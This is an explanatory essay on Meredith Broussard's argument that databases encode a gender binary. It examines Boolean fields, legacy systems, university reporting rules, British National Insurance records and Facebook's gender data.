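# Meredith Broussard on how databases encode a gender binary

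## Broussard's argument and the ideas behind it

Meredith Broussard, a former computer scientist turned journalist, is a professor of data journalism at New York University. Since 2019 she has argued that many computer systems are still based on mid-twentieth-century ideas about gender. These systems assume a gender binary, in which everyone is either male or female and never changes. They have no category for nonbinary people, whose gender is not simply male or female, and they cause trouble for trans people, whose gender differs from the sex recorded at birth. Broussard accepts the usual explanation, that social norms change slowly. She also offers a more mundane one, that the binary is built into the design of databases and old databases are expensive to change.

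Broussard's interest in the subject started on a train in Philadelphia, according to the bank Capital One's write-up of a talk she gave in 2021. She was running late, had no cash and wanted to use her husband's monthly pass, but it had a big "M" sticker, for male. She guessed that the stickers caused problems for trans passengers, and later learned that they did.

She made the argument in *When Binary Code Won't Accommodate Nonbinary People* (2019), an essay in the online magazine Slate that the think tank New America reposted that October. The 2021 talk, *Gender, Allyship & Public Interest Technology*, was an invited lecture at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Encoding Gender* is the last of 26 short essays in *You Are Not Expected to Understand This* (2022), a collection about influential computer code. Its editor, Torie Bosch, also edited the series in which the Slate essay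 appeared, and the publisher advertises the book with that essay's main example, university databases that accept only two genders. *More Than a Glitch* (2023), Broussard's book on race, gender and disability in technology, has a chapter on the subject, "Gender Rights and Databases", and Time published an adaptation the same year. The Time version adds British history and airport scanners but drops nearly everything about computer memory, so the Slate essay is still the main source for her technical explanation.

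### From paper form to database

An enrolment card might have blanks for surname and first name and, below them, two boxes marked M and F. To computerise these records, a programmer turns the stack of cards into a table, where each card becomes a row, or record, and each blank becomes a field, one slot in the record. The programmer also writes a schema, the design of the database, which fixes what fields exist, what each may hold and how they relate. Every field has a data type, the kind of value it accepts, such as text, a number or true/false. A missing value is marked as null. Broussard learned to program this way in the 1990s. She writes in Time that programmers had been turning existing paperwork into code since 1951, when the US Census Bureau started using mainframe computers.

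Moving records from paper to a database takes away some of a clerk's discretion. On paper, a clerk who meets a person whom neither gender box fits can leave both empty or write a note in the margin, and can cross out an old entry years later. In a database, the clerk can enter only what the schema allows. Offices once decided case by case who could enter a value, who could change it, and when, but database designers have to decide this in advance for everyone. In the Slate essay, Broussard describes meetings where designers go through the fields one by one and ask, for instance, what to do when someone marries or divorces and takes a new name. The example shows that these designers could imagine a record changing, but only in ways their society considered ordinary.

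The resulting system may then stay in service for decades. A legacy system is an old computer system that is still in use and that other systems depend on. This dependence makes it hard to modify, because changing one field may break every program that reads it.

Broussard uses "sex" for the biological category and "gender" for a socially constructed one, which she regards as a spectrum. Databases seldom make this distinction. The field she learned to build, for example, was labeled "gender" but held M or F. Such a field might record a person's anatomy, legal status or gender identity, and the schema doesn't specify which. All three readings give the same letter for cisgender people, whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth, but they can conflict for trans and nonbinary people.

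### Four claims

Broussard doesn't set her argument out in numbered steps, but it contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Designers copied the social norms of the 1950s into computer records.
2. Scarce memory and strict data types fixed those norms in place.
3. The resulting records harm trans and nonbinary people.
4. Institutions can change the systems if they will pay for it.

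Broussard bases her claim about copied norms partly on her own training and partly on looking through the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, which holds nearly all the canonical papers of computer science. The earliest mention of gender she reports there is in a 1958 paper on machine translation. She writes in Time that for the next twenty years every mention of gender concerned translation, mostly getting pronouns right. This is decent evidence that academic computer scientists gave gender no thought, but it is less direct evidence about the people who built payroll and benefits systems, who had little reason to publish in computing journals.

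Broussard has not settled on how far anyone *meant* to enforce the binary. In the Slate essay she quotes a friend who recalls that "nobody imagined that gender would need to be an editable field", which describes an oversight, but she also calls designers "committed to replicating a rigid, retrograde status quo". At NeurIPS she described the early coding decisions as efforts, "sometimes deliberate", to enforce 1950s ideas; two years later, in Time, she called them "often deliberate". In *Why Sexism, Racism and Ableism in Tech are 'More than a Glitch'*, a Good Robot interview about the book, she talked about unconscious bias, with small groups of similar people designing for themselves. Different offices may well have had different motives. The rest of her argument requires only that designers carried over what their forms took for granted, a claim that needs no proof of motive. Showing that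 the decisions were deliberate would take more evidence, ideally records from an office that considered the question and refused.

Broussard traces the persistence of the binary partly to the cost of memory. Memory was expensive until the late 1990s, so programmers learned to store everything in as little space as possible. A yes/no value takes less room than a letter, and she told The Good Robot that anything that could be a binary became one. Other programmers then wrote software that read the field and could handle nothing else, so the design outlasted the shortage. This explanation seems right, but it depends on her claim about norms, because saving space is a reason to allow only two values only if two already seem like enough. There is also evidence that the binary persists without a shortage. In her chapter *Outlier*, Catherine D'Ignazio, a software developer and scholar of data and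 feminism, cites a 2018 survey by Os Keyes of 58 technical papers on software that guesses gender from photographs of faces. About 95 percent of the papers treated gender as binary, although the researchers did not face the memory costs of a 1960s mainframe. The memory explanation would look weakest for a system whose records had room for another value but whose owners still wouldn't use it.

Broussard's evidence of harm is mostly testimony. Zemí Yukiyú Atabey, a nonbinary graduate student at NYU, told her that on most forms "there is no option". Kayden Reff, a nonbinary teenager from Maryland, testified in court that binary pronouns feel "as though ice is being poured down my back". Information is also lost. Eleanor Drage, who co-hosts The Good Robot, described a friend at the United Nations who had carefully collected data on people outside the binary, then found that the organisation's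 system had no field for it. Broussard replied that this happens all the time. Because such people are a small share of the population, designers could be tempted to treat them as errors in the data. D'Ignazio cites a 2016 estimate that 0.6 percent of the US population is transgender, and argues that the few people who look like outliers in a small data set are what one should expect to find across a whole country.

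Broussard answers "Absolutely, yes" in Time to the question of whether systems can change, and in the Slate essay she calls it "a matter of will and funding". Her own university changed its systems over several years, at a cost of millions of dollars. She doesn't expect companies to do the same unprompted, because the pursuit of profit gives them no reason to repair old code. Calling change a matter of will and funding also assumes that the institution paying for the work is free to decide what its records may hold. In one of her examples, however, the law changed first. When the United States legalised same-sex marriage, programmers had to rework databases that permitted marriages only between a man and a woman, a job they nicknamed "Y2gay".

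### Why not a glitch

Broussard's argument about gender is part of a larger one about bias in technology. She defines a glitch as "a temporary blip" (quoted in a 2023 review in American Scientist) and objects that companies use the idea to excuse failures that have social causes, which will go on to produce more failures. Her standard example is Google's image software, which labelled pictures of Black men as gorillas. Google apologised and removed "gorilla" from the list of possible labels but, by her account, did nothing about the underlying problem. She also cites an investigation by The Markup, a news organisation that examines algorithms, which found that mortgage-approval software in the United States was 40 to 80 percent more likely to turn down borrowers of color than white borrowers. Broussard attributes this to the software having learned from the records of a housing market with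 a long history of discrimination.

Gender fields fit this thesis in a slightly different way, because a person specified the two permitted values rather than software learning them from biased data. When the system rejects a third answer, it is working as designed. That makes the gender field arguably Broussard's clearest example of a fault in the design itself. The fault is also unusually easy to inspect, because anyone with access can read a schema, while the patterns inside a trained model are much harder to examine. Sim (2024), in *Meredith Broussard, More Than a Glitch*, a review for the *International Journal of Communication*, takes the gender chapter as a case for databases that represent gender as a spectrum, but does not go into the technical explanation.

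Broussard calls the attitude behind such systems technochauvinism, the belief that technological solutions are superior to others. She coined the word while researching her earlier book, *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018), after noticing that she had heard the same promises about technology for decades. She told The Good Robot that technochauvinists believe a decision made with a computer is more neutral and objective than one made without. She opens the Slate essay with an apparent example, in which a professor presented somebody's design decision as a fact about computers. Manahil Bandukwala, a college student, had complained on Twitter about a computer science professor who told the class that programs can only have two genders, and that people changing theirs had broken the university's system.

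Broussard cites *Data Feminism* (2020), by D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein, to show that the binary is itself a decision. They compare the binary to the Golden Gate Bridge and Facebook's advertising platform. The bridge is physical, the platform is virtual and the binary is conceptual, but people built all three in a particular time and place. If that's right, a designer can't defend a two-value field by saying that it merely copies nature. But showing that people built the binary doesn't show that it works badly, and a classification that suits more than 99 percent of a population will serve many purposes well enough. Someone could also accept their account of gender and reply that the field records sex.

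D'Ignazio doesn't conclude that every database needs more categories. In *Outlier* she describes a study of how political journalists treat men and women on Twitter, which used only two categories because the binary was the source of the inequality being measured. For hiring and promotion, she suggests that it may be best to hide gender altogether. Adding a category can also fail to capture how people identify. When Nepal's government added "third gender" to its census, many of the people it had in mind did not identify with the term and were more likely to call themselves kothi or methi. Even accurate records can be dangerous, because a nonbinary entry in a small enough population can identify the person and expose them to discrimination or worse. Broussard's claim about harm therefore has to allow that, although some people are worse off when a database has no category for them, others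 may be safer.

### "Data violence"

In the Slate essay, Broussard uses a stronger term for the harm, "data violence", which she takes from Anna Lauren Hoffmann, an information scholar at the University of Washington. In the definition Broussard takes from Hoffmann's *Data, Technology, and Gender*, the term means the harm that trans and gender-nonconforming people suffer from government systems and everyday information systems. Hoffmann (2020) later widened it in *Terms of inclusion* to cover "material, symbolic, and other violences" that data technologies and their owners inflict on anyone. She based the term on the legal scholar Dean Spade's "administrative violence", which mainly concerns the state, and extended his idea to private companies. In 2023 Broussard wrote in Time, in her own voice, that a system with only two gender options is "a kind of violence".

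An obvious objection is that this stretches the word "violence", which ordinarily means physical force, usually intended, and a drop-down menu has no intentions. *Data Violence*, from the National High School Ethics Bowl, a debating competition for American schools, puts a version of this objection to students by asking whether software can be sexist or racist when it has no attitudes. The term is also too broad to show how bad a given case is, since it covers both a sign-up form with two options and one of Hoffmann's historical examples, the population records that helped the Nazis find their victims.

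The best reply drops intention and looks at what people lose. Spade's point, as Data Smart Schools' *Thinking against data science* (2019) relays it in a summary of an essay by Keyes, is that administrative systems force people into narrow categories of gender "in order to get their basic needs met". The artist and researcher Mimi Onuoha gives a similar test in *On Algorithmic Violence* (2017): an automated system commits violence when it prevents people from meeting those needs. Some cases pass the test easily. The *Columbia Law Review* article *Gender Data in the Automated Administrative State* opens with a man named Toby, who suffered a debilitating injury at work. His employer ticked "Female" on the compensation form, which matched his sex at birth and his personnel file. The state's fraud-detection software compared the form with other state records, found "male" in them, and denied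 the claim. Nobody had to intend anything for an injured man to go without his money. (A third gender option wouldn't have helped him, incidentally. His trouble was that some of his records had changed and one had not.)

The reply works for Toby. It does much less for another of Broussard's examples, the red line that Microsoft Word draws under the pronouns ze and zem, which is insulting but keeps nobody from food or medical care. Her argument needs only the plainer claim that these systems do harm, and "violence" mostly adds a dispute about vocabulary. Not everyone in the field would agree. Andersen

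In *Wrapped Up in the Cis-Tem*, Andersen (2025) argues that critics of algorithms rarely get beyond the mild term "bias" and so miss what trans people go through.

Hoffmann and Broussard disagree about the remedy. In *Terms of inclusion* Hoffmann argues that "tweaks to data input fields are insufficient". Her example is the dating app Tinder, which added gender options after reports that other users were harassing trans people. The company won praise and more detailed user data, which has commercial value, but trans users still had to look after their own safety. Hoffmann wants to challenge the power of the companies and agencies that classify people, and she suspects that better forms help them avoid that challenge. Broussard is more of a reformer and would like the forms fixed. Hoffmann makes a good case that new options on Tinder don't stop harassment, but her argument is weaker against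 correcting a personnel file like Toby's, since he lost his claim because of the wrong letter.

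## A student record: how a field for gender becomes hard to change

Correcting one person's letter in a database takes a clerk a few seconds. Changing which letters the field accepts can take years. To explain why, Broussard makes up a short record in her Slate essay and gives the data type of each field:

| Field | Data type |
|---|---|
| First and last name (one field each) | string |
| Gender, either M or F | Boolean |
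| Two lines of the address (one field each) | string |
| Postal code | number |

A string is a series of text characters. A Boolean holds true or false, stored as 1 or 0. A programmer who uses a Boolean for gender has to decide which number means male, and every program that reads the field has to follow the same convention. It's easy to pick the wrong type even for less sensitive fields. Boston postal codes, for instance, begin with a zero, which a number field would drop.

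### How much room a Boolean saves

A bit is the smallest unit of computer storage, a single 0 or 1. A letter normally takes eight bits, or one byte. M is 01001101 and F is 01000110. Broussard points out that a Boolean can do the same job with one bit. For a million records, letters take 1,000,000 bytes, while Booleans take 125,000 if the programmer packs eight people's values into each byte. The blogger Terence Eden, in *Some thoughts on "Hacking the Cis-tem"*, finds the choice of 0 and 1 understandable for computers with only tens of kilobytes of memory.

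The saving is small next to the rest of the record, though. If each person's names and address take up 100 characters, a million records fill about 100 million bytes, and packing the gender field saves less than 1 percent of that. Some databases don't save even this much. PostgreSQL is a widely used open-source database, and its manual page *Boolean Type* gives the size of a Boolean as one byte, the same as a letter in Broussard's example. In *Boolean type storage format*, Gataric (2012) asked the PostgreSQL mailing list how the database stores Booleans, and another user replied that it doesn't seem to pack them together.

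Many older databases probably had no Boolean type. An early edition of the PostgreSQL manual calls Boolean "the SQL99 type", after the 1999 version of SQL, the standard language for databases. Before then, the obvious choice was a one-character code, like the M or F that Broussard learned to use, and a field like that could also hold an X.

Binary code doesn't require two categories either, so the professor who told Bandukwala's class that programs can only have two genders was wrong. Two bits have four combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11), and each further bit doubles the number, so a byte has 256. Going from two categories to four would add 125,000 bytes per million records in a packed file, and nothing in a database that already uses a byte for each person's gender.

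The international standard for recording sex, first issued in 1977, had room to spare as well. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Codes for the representation of human sexes* (2022), uses a single digit: 0 for not known, 1 for male, 2 for female and 9 for not applicable. According to the database writer Joe Celko, in *Sex Codes*, 9 is for legal "persons" such as companies. So the standard has four codes but only two sexes, and it leaves the digits 3 to 8 unused. Scarce memory can't explain that, because a 3 takes exactly as much room as a 2. The text gives a different basis, the "predominant practices of the countries involved", which is close to Broussard's claim that designers copied social norms. (The 2022 edition also makes clear that the codes don't cover gender identity.)

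Broussard's second practical reason for the Boolean is that it gives users fewer chances to enter bad data. That is a good reason to avoid a blank text box but a poor one for stopping at two options, since a menu of four prevents typing errors just as well. The better technical explanation for why the field is hard to change is that many other programs read it.

### What breaks

NYU's student information system, Albert, lets students record a gender identity separately from their legal sex. Broussard writes that dozens or even hundreds of other systems exchange data with Albert every hour. To show why these connections made it difficult to record gender identity separately, she imagines an older system with a Boolean field called Sex, though she doesn't claim that Albert stored sex this way. In her example, the designers rename the field LegalSex, change its type to string and add a second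 string field, GenderIdentity.

Suppose a housing program reads the old field to assign rooms. Several things can now go wrong, one after another:

1. The program asks for Sex, finds no field with that name and stops.
2. A programmer corrects the name, but the program expects true or false and gets text. A strict programming language rejects it. A looser one may carry on regardless: when Python has to treat text as true or false, anything that isn't empty counts as true, so M and F would both come out as the same sex.
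3. A programmer fixes the type too, but the original rule was "if male, use this hall; otherwise, use that one". A student marked X goes to the women's hall, and nobody sees an error message.

The first failure is arguably the least bad, because someone notices it. Broussard's point about cost is easy to believe if the work must be repeated across a hundred connected systems, some run by outside companies.

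Engineers have a standard way to avoid the break. They keep Sex, add LegalSex and GenderIdentity beside it, and write code that fills in the old field from the new ones. The old programs keep working while staff move them to the new fields one at a time. They can delete Sex once no program reads it. Broussard's example describes the crudest way to make the change, which a careful team would avoid.

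But the translation needs a rule for every value in the new fields, so someone has to decide what the old field will hold for a nonbinary student. A Boolean field can hold true, false or, if the database allows it, null. PostgreSQL treats null as "unknown", so a nonbinary student recorded as null would look the same as someone who had skipped the question.

NYU mostly avoids the problem by continuing to rely on legal sex. NYU's *Updating Your Student Records in Albert* explains that legal sex is a required field, which the university uses for reports to state and federal agencies and for room assignments, although students can ask for housing that disregards it. Gender identity is optional and for internal use only. Students can choose woman, man or nonbinary, and can change their answer at any time. To change legal sex, they need a document, such as a passport or a letter from a doctor or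 social worker.

This is an improvement for students, but a smaller change than Broussard's essay might suggest, because the field that outside agencies depend on is still there. Some of the time such changes take also goes to deliberation rather than programming. NYU Local's *NYU Adds Pronouns and Name Pronunciation Features to Albert* reports that a group of students, staff and faculty spent a year and a half examining pronouns and related questions before NYU added pronouns to Albert.

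### Even digits female, odd digits male

Other universities have published their translation rules. Under the University of Vermont's *Guidance for Collecting and Reporting Demographic Data on Sexual Orientation, Gender* (2026), the university reports a nonbinary student in federal enrolment counts as female if the student's ID number ends in an even digit and as male if it ends in an odd one. It reports the same student as "unknown" to its health insurers, some of which accept only male, female or unknown.

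At Ohio State, the field held M, F or U (undeclared) until 2023, when the university added X. But the university's *Legal Sex* (2024) states that official reports count every U and X as male. Ithaca College's student newspaper, The Ithacan, reported that the college split its nonbinary students between male and female according to the existing ratio of men to women. The manual for one student-record product, Jenzabar's *IPEDS Settings*, describes software that does this calculation for colleges.

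These rules exist because the federal survey of colleges, IPEDS, requires them to report every student in one of two columns. The 2023–24 form, the National Center for Education Statistics' *Fall Enrollment for 4-year degree-granting institutions*, had a supplementary count for "another gender", but colleges still had to allocate those students to men or women everywhere else. A May 2025 version of the form for later years, in the center's *Integrated Postsecondary Education Data System (IPEDS) 2024-25 through 2026-27* (2025), dropped the supplementary count and changed "gender" to "sex". Both versions include instructions not to ask the students to choose a column themselves.

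The choice of rule barely affects the totals. In a college with 6,000 women, 3,900 men and 100 nonbinary students, Ohio State's rule would make the student body 60.0 percent female, Vermont's about 60.5 percent, and Ithaca's 60.6 percent. Any of these figures is good enough for studying enrolment, but none of them shows the nonbinary students. Ithaca's method also works only for totals. An old program that looks up one student at a time needs a value for that student, which is presumably why somebody at Vermont thought of using the ID number.

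Ohio State is also a useful test of Broussard's technical explanation. Its field already held letters, so it could store an X without a new data type. But the report that drew on the field was still binary.

### Husbands and wives

The databases that programmers had to rework for same-sex marriage had a similar problem, although their design saved no memory. The nickname "Y2gay" plays on Y2K, the costly repair of systems that stored years as two digits. It became attached to *Gay marriage*, a 2008 essay by the programmer Sam Hughes that works through fourteen possible database designs, published on his website Things Of Interest.

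In the worst of them, men and women have separate tables, and each man's record has a slot for the ID number of his wife. Allowing two men to marry would mean rebuilding the whole thing. Hughes thinks a real system would look more like his seventh design, in which everyone is in one table, with a field for sex, and a second table lists marriages:

| Field in the marriage table | What it holds |
|---|---|
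| husband_id | ID number of a person whose sex is male |
| wife_id | ID number of a person whose sex is female |
| marriage_date | date |
| divorce_date | date, or null if the marriage continues |

An ID number takes the same space whether the column is called husband_id or partner_1_id, so only the social rule explains this design. The rule is in the column names and in checks that stop anyone from entering two men or two women. To allow same-sex marriage, a programmer removes the checks and, for politeness, renames the columns. The renaming will break any program that uses husband_id, as in Broussard's example. The programmer also has to add a check that stops anyone from being entered as their own spouse, which the old rule did as a side effect.

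The old design affects trans people too. If every husband must be male, the database has to either stop a married man from changing his recorded sex or keep a marriage that breaks its rule. Hughes eventually removes sex from the design because the system no longer needs it to decide who can marry.

His conclusion is less political than Broussard's. In a follow-up after the US Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage, *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), he argues that however flexible a schema is, "it will always be possible to create data which cannot fit into it". He advises programmers to change their schemas regularly, so that they are good at it when a change is necessary. This seems right about the work involved, since an organisation that alters its database every month will add a new gender field much more easily than one that hasn't changed its schema since 1985. His advice doesn't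 help much with deciding what the field should hold.

### What programmers do now

Programmers still write software that treats gender as binary, which should have become rare if scarce memory were the main cause. The best direct evidence is *Beyond the Boolean* (Bouma-Sims and Acar, 2023), which cites Broussard's essay. In June 2021, Bouma-Sims and Acar searched 11 programming forums on Reddit for words such as "gender" and "transgender" and collected 917 threads. Most were irrelevant, but 244 included code or descriptions of software that used gender. Of these, 80 treated it as binary and nine added a third option, while 149 gave too little detail to tell. In at least 38 of those 149, the software stored gender as text, so a programmer who thinks of gender as binary doesn't necessarily store it as a Boolean.

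People asked for or gave advice on how to handle gender data in only 16 of the 917 threads. Those who asked a direct question generally got helpful answers. Links to articles on the subject got worse responses, and the busiest thread, about Google removing labels like "man" and "woman" from an image-recognition service, drew over 480 mostly hostile comments.

Bouma-Sims and Acar also interviewed 15 developers, who were much more sympathetic. Seven favoured treating gender as a spectrum, often with a text box, three wanted male, female and other, and only one wanted a strict binary. None liked the ISO/IEC codes the interviewer showed them, and only one had seen the codes before. Several needed time to think before they could answer questions about gender, which fits the "nobody imagined" version of Broussard's account better than the deliberate one.

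Neither half of the study can show how common binary fields are in working software. The Reddit sample depends on keywords, and nearly half the threads came from a forum for people learning to program. Many posts were school exercises, including several copies of what looked like the same homework on body mass index. The interviewees were few and young, with a median age of 23, and may have given a researcher the answers they thought he wanted. The exercises do suggest that students were still learning to build two-value gender fields when memory was cheap, a generation after Broussard learned to in the 1990s.

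Researchers also often treat gender as binary. *Much Ado About Gender* (Pinney, Raj and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 598 papers from 2017 to 2021 on search engines and recommendation systems. Gender was a variable of interest in 73 of them, and most of these treated it as binary, some after acknowledging that it isn't.

### Broussard's remedies, and what they cost

Broussard suggests in Time that organisations first ask whether a form needs a question about gender. If it does, she says they should make the answer optional, let people change it privately without explaining themselves to a stranger on the phone, and offer more than two options or a space to write an answer. She adds that they then need to redesign the systems behind the form.

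In *Revisiting Gendered Web Forms*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 350 people about how they react to such forms. Of these, 212 were nonbinary and 138 were men or women, some of them trans. Each participant imagined seeing a doctor, joining a social media site or joining a dating app, then looked at five versions of the gender question. The table gives the percentage of nonbinary participants who said they would refuse to fill in each version if it were mandatory.

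| Form | Doctor | Social media | Dating app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 21 | 51 | 78 |
| Male, female or other | 0 | 15 | 45 |
| Male, female or "something else" (with text box) | 3 | 18 | 28 |
| Text box only | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| Seven checkboxes, tick any | 2 | 10 | 10 |

Most of the men and women also rated the two-option form worst. The exact figures probably don't carry over to the general public, since the researchers recruited online, partly through groups for trans people, and the forms were imaginary. People put up with a bad form when they need the service, as with a doctor rather than a dating app, and then some of them give a false answer. One participant wrote, "I would just lie about my gender on the form." A two-option field therefore collects some wrong data that nobody can tell apart from the right data. Any loss of quality from Broussard's remedies has to be weighed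 against these errors.

Dropping the question is the simplest remedy, but without data on gender, an organisation can't check whether it pays or promotes people fairly. Scheuerman and colleagues suggest asking for what the organisation needs, such as pronouns on a social network or relevant anatomy at a clinic. The answers should be more accurate for those purposes than a gender field.

Making the question optional leaves gaps, and the people who skip it may differ from those who answer. Storing "prefer not to say" as a value separate from null helps. The University of Vermont offers that option, but its rule for federal counts treats students who decline to answer the same way as nonbinary students.

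Private edits make comparisons over time harder. Ohio State University tells its analysts to note which term their data come from, because students can change their legal sex. A database can keep a dated history of changes, but anyone who can read that history can see who has transitioned. An edit in one system also may not reach the others, which is how Toby lost his compensation claim.

Offering more gender options makes each group smaller. Ohio State University protects students' identities by publishing figures only for groups of five or more, so a long list of genders may produce a table with many blanks. Letting students tick several boxes adds to the difficulty. The University of Vermont recommends eleven choices and allows any combination, but its translation rules don't clearly cover a student who ticks only "Transgender", or one who ticks both "Male/man" and "Nonbinary".

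A text box was the most popular form among nonbinary participants in all three settings of the Scheuerman survey, but its answers take the most work to use. People will type "woman", "Female", "f" and some joke answers, and software can't count or match these until someone has sorted them. One participant worried that free text could make matching on a dating app impossible. Another liked the text box because it gets in the way of data collection.

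A commenter on Eden's post recalls working on vCard, a format for electronic contact cards, when the first proposal was a field for sex with the values 0 and 1. The group replaced it with free text for gender, which works well on a contact card because a person reads the answer. But for an enrolment report, someone at the university would still have to sort thousands of answers into men and women, and the students would never see how.

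## Two systems that could have held more: British national insurance and Facebook

Broussard opens her Time article with Jonathan Ferguson, a British civil servant whose official change of sex from female to male made the newspapers in January 1958. She imagines someone amending the register with a fountain pen, and thinks programmers began building ideas about gender into code at about the same time. Her source is *Hacking the Cis-tem* (2019), by the historian Mar Hicks, which draws on British government files. The National Archives opened most of these files only after Hicks's repeated requests. The files are the best evidence for Broussard's suggestion that some officials enforced the binary on purpose, but they are hard to reconcile with her explanation that computer memory was scarce.

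### Ferguson's pay and other people's cards

Ferguson had flown supply planes in the Second World War and was writing handbooks for pilots at the Ministry of Supply. Once his birth registration listed him as male, his employer moved him to a higher-paid job category, although his work stayed the same. The civil service paid women less and usually kept them in separate grades. A member of parliament demanded to know what proof a civil servant needed to get a raise this way, and the Treasury worried that Ferguson might claim the male rate for his earlier years too. Around the same time, the Admiralty advised a trans woman on its staff to delay official recognition until at least January 1960, because she would earn less as a woman until equal pay arrived.

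Most trans people who wrote to the government wanted a correction to their National Insurance card. In Hicks's account, the card mattered mainly for work and pensions, though Broussard describes it as the key to healthcare. Workers had to show it to employers, and it gave their birth name and gender. Many trans people could hardly get a job without a corrected card. They began writing to the Ministry of Pensions and National Insurance as early as 1954, and hundreds had written by the 1970s.

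The Ministry opened a file on each person. Applicants had to find witnesses, usually including a doctor, to vouch for their gender. Officially, nobody ever changed sex, so the Ministry treated each case as a mistake on the birth certificate. It did so even for the Admiralty employee, who had two biological children with her wife. Officials also favoured applicants with steady jobs, especially white-collar professionals. Still, they did amend cards, and one senior official recommended "a lenient and sympathetic attitude". The Ministry's letters used whatever name and title the person preferred.

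### The compatibility check failure

The Ministry ran one of the largest computer installations in the world. It started with the LEO II and in 1962 added the more powerful EMIDEC 2400, whose programs handled over 32 million accounts. In the mid-1960s both machines were "working to capacity" on a new earnings-based pension scheme, and clerks still used ledger books to pay most pensioners. To computerise everything, women in typing pools had to punch the details of each account onto cards. The Ministry expected this to take a year even if it treated the job like a wartime operation.

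In the mid-1970s the Ministry stopped amending cards. From April 1975, employers collected contributions along with income tax, mostly at the same rates for men and women, and workers no longer had to show their cards. Officials told trans applicants that there was therefore no need to change anything.

Among themselves, officials gave other reasons. In June 1975 one wrote that a card in a woman's name might encourage "a man", meaning a trans woman, to think herself entitled to a woman's benefits. Women could draw a state pension at 60, five years earlier than men. The official added that she might use the card as identification while "masquerading in the opposite sex". Hicks points out that officials contradicted themselves, since they thought the card was too unimportant to correct but also worried about what a trans woman could do with a corrected one.

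Two memos from early 1980 describe how the computer system treated these people. The account of each "known transsexual" carried an indicator, an extra mark in the record. As Hicks reconstructs the process, it worked roughly like this:

1. A query or claim comes in, and the program finds the indicator on the account.
2. The program reports a "compatibility check failure".
3. The account drops out of automatic processing.
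4. Staff in a special section resolve the failure by hand or partly by hand, starting with a form called RD25.

Normally a failed check means that something in the data is wrong. Here the Ministry had arranged the failure in advance.

Hicks argues that the Ministry chose this arrangement. Officials already had written instructions for "run of the mill" cases, so programmers could have put those instructions into the software and left only the difficult cases to staff. This supports Hicks's argument but doesn't prove it, because a few hundred accounts out of 32 million is about one in 100,000, and plenty of offices would leave such rare cases to clerks. The special section may also have protected people's privacy. The Ministry let only fairly senior staff see the files, and one of the 1980 memos concerns refunds in "age/sex disclosure cases". Hicks thinks the manual handling made benefits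 more likely to arrive late or not at all, but gives no figures.

The 1975 memo is much stronger evidence. It shows that an office considered whether to recognise a change of sex and refused, for reasons unrelated to what a computer could store. Broussard's word "deliberate" fairly describes this decision, even if it doesn't describe the choice of every programmer who copied two boxes from a form.

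### How much tape a letter would have used

The Ministry's figures allow an estimate of the tape and time needed to store more. Its magnetic tape held 200 characters per inch, so one extra character for each of 32 million accounts would have taken about two and a half miles of tape, compared with the almost 1,200 miles the EMIDEC used in its first year. The machine read over 20,000 characters per second, so the extra character would have added a little under half an hour to a complete run through the accounts. The extra tape and time would have mattered, but they would hardly have been prohibitive. By 1980 the Ministry was in fact storing an extra item about gender, the indicator.

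The memory explanation also doesn't fit the timing. The Ministry was fairly accommodating in the mid-1960s, when the machines had no capacity to spare, and became strict a decade later. If scarce computing power had caused the rigidity, the rules should have been strictest then, in the mid-1960s. This history also complicates Broussard's claim that designers copied the norms of the 1950s, because the Ministry was more generous in that decade than under its later policy. Hicks argues that officials used the new system to justify withdrawing something they had previously granted.

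The study is less informative about nonbinary people. The Ministry was refusing to let people move from one category to the other, and neither the paper records nor the computer offered a third. Hicks cites a 1963 memo in which an official remarks that "quite a number of these people do change sex more than once", which suggests that some might have wanted a third category. But programmers couldn't have determined which pension age and benefits went with it.

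### Facebook's spare value

Facebook started in 2004, when storage was cheap and the company had no old records to preserve. In the journal article *The gender binary will not be deprogrammed*, Rena Bivens, a media scholar at Carleton University, traced the company's first ten years of decisions about gender. The original profile page offered only "male" and "female", but users could skip the question, so the database had to allow three values: 0 for undefined, 1 for female and 2 for male. In the abstract, Bivens calls this "an important fissure for non-binary possibilities". The possibilities were limited, since a 0 could equally mean that someone hadn't got round to answering.

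Facebook soon tried to get rid of the zeros. In June 2008 it began pressing users to state their sex, as the Los Angeles Times' *He? She? Facebook wants to know your gender* (2008) reported. The company explained that when it didn't know a user's sex, its software produced sentences about people who had tagged "themself" in a photo, and that translators had trouble too. It later added a compulsory question to the sign-up page, with two possible answers. A summary of the study by Carleton University (2016) gives a more commercial explanation, that the optional field became an obstacle once gender data proved valuable to the company.

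In February 2014, Facebook added a "custom" setting with 56 further options, such as agender and genderqueer, and asked anyone who used it to choose he, she or they as their pronoun. A year later it let users of the US English version type in their own term. For some time the sign-up page still had only two gender options, so nonbinary people had to give a false answer before they could reach the custom setting. Bivens notes that doing so broke Facebook's rule against providing false information.

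### From the screen to the advertiser

To find out what happened to these answers, Bivens queried Facebook's Graph API, the interface through which other programs request data from the site. The gender it returned depended on the user's chosen pronoun. It returned "female" for a user who chose "gender questioning" and "she", and no gender for a user who chose "they".

The rule hasn't changed. *User*, a 2026 reference page for programmers from Facebook's parent company, Meta, states that the value for a custom gender is based on the pronoun, and that Meta omits the value if the pronoun is neutral. The table shows what happens to the same answer with two different pronouns.

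| Stage | "Gender questioning", she | "Gender questioning", they |
|---|---|---|
| Profile page | gender questioning | gender questioning |
| Gender other programs receive | female | none |
| Ad aimed at women | can see it | excluded |
| Ad aimed at everyone | can see it | can see it |
| Advertiser's report | female | unknown |

The rows about advertising combine several documents. Facebook said in 2014 that it would target ads at users with a custom gender by pronoun, according to WBUR's *New Gender Options For Facebook Users* (2014), an Associated Press story. In Meta's *Basic Targeting*, advertisers can choose code 1 for men or 2 for women, and they reach everyone if they choose neither. These codes are the reverse of those Bivens found in the user database. Gender targeting became slightly less strict in May 2025, when Meta began letting advertisers use gender as a suggestion, according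 to its *Version 23.0* (2025).

Advertisers then receive a report with three rows. The sample in Meta's *Ads Insights API* has 7,346 clicks from women, 3,788 from men and 79 from "unknown". Meta's *Age Gender Reach Breakdown* uses "unknown" for accounts with a gender "not identified as either female or male". But Meta's *Insights API Breakdowns* labels the leftover group "not specified" and describes it as people who don't list their gender. A nonbinary user who chose "they" therefore probably appears in the same row as someone who left the question blank.

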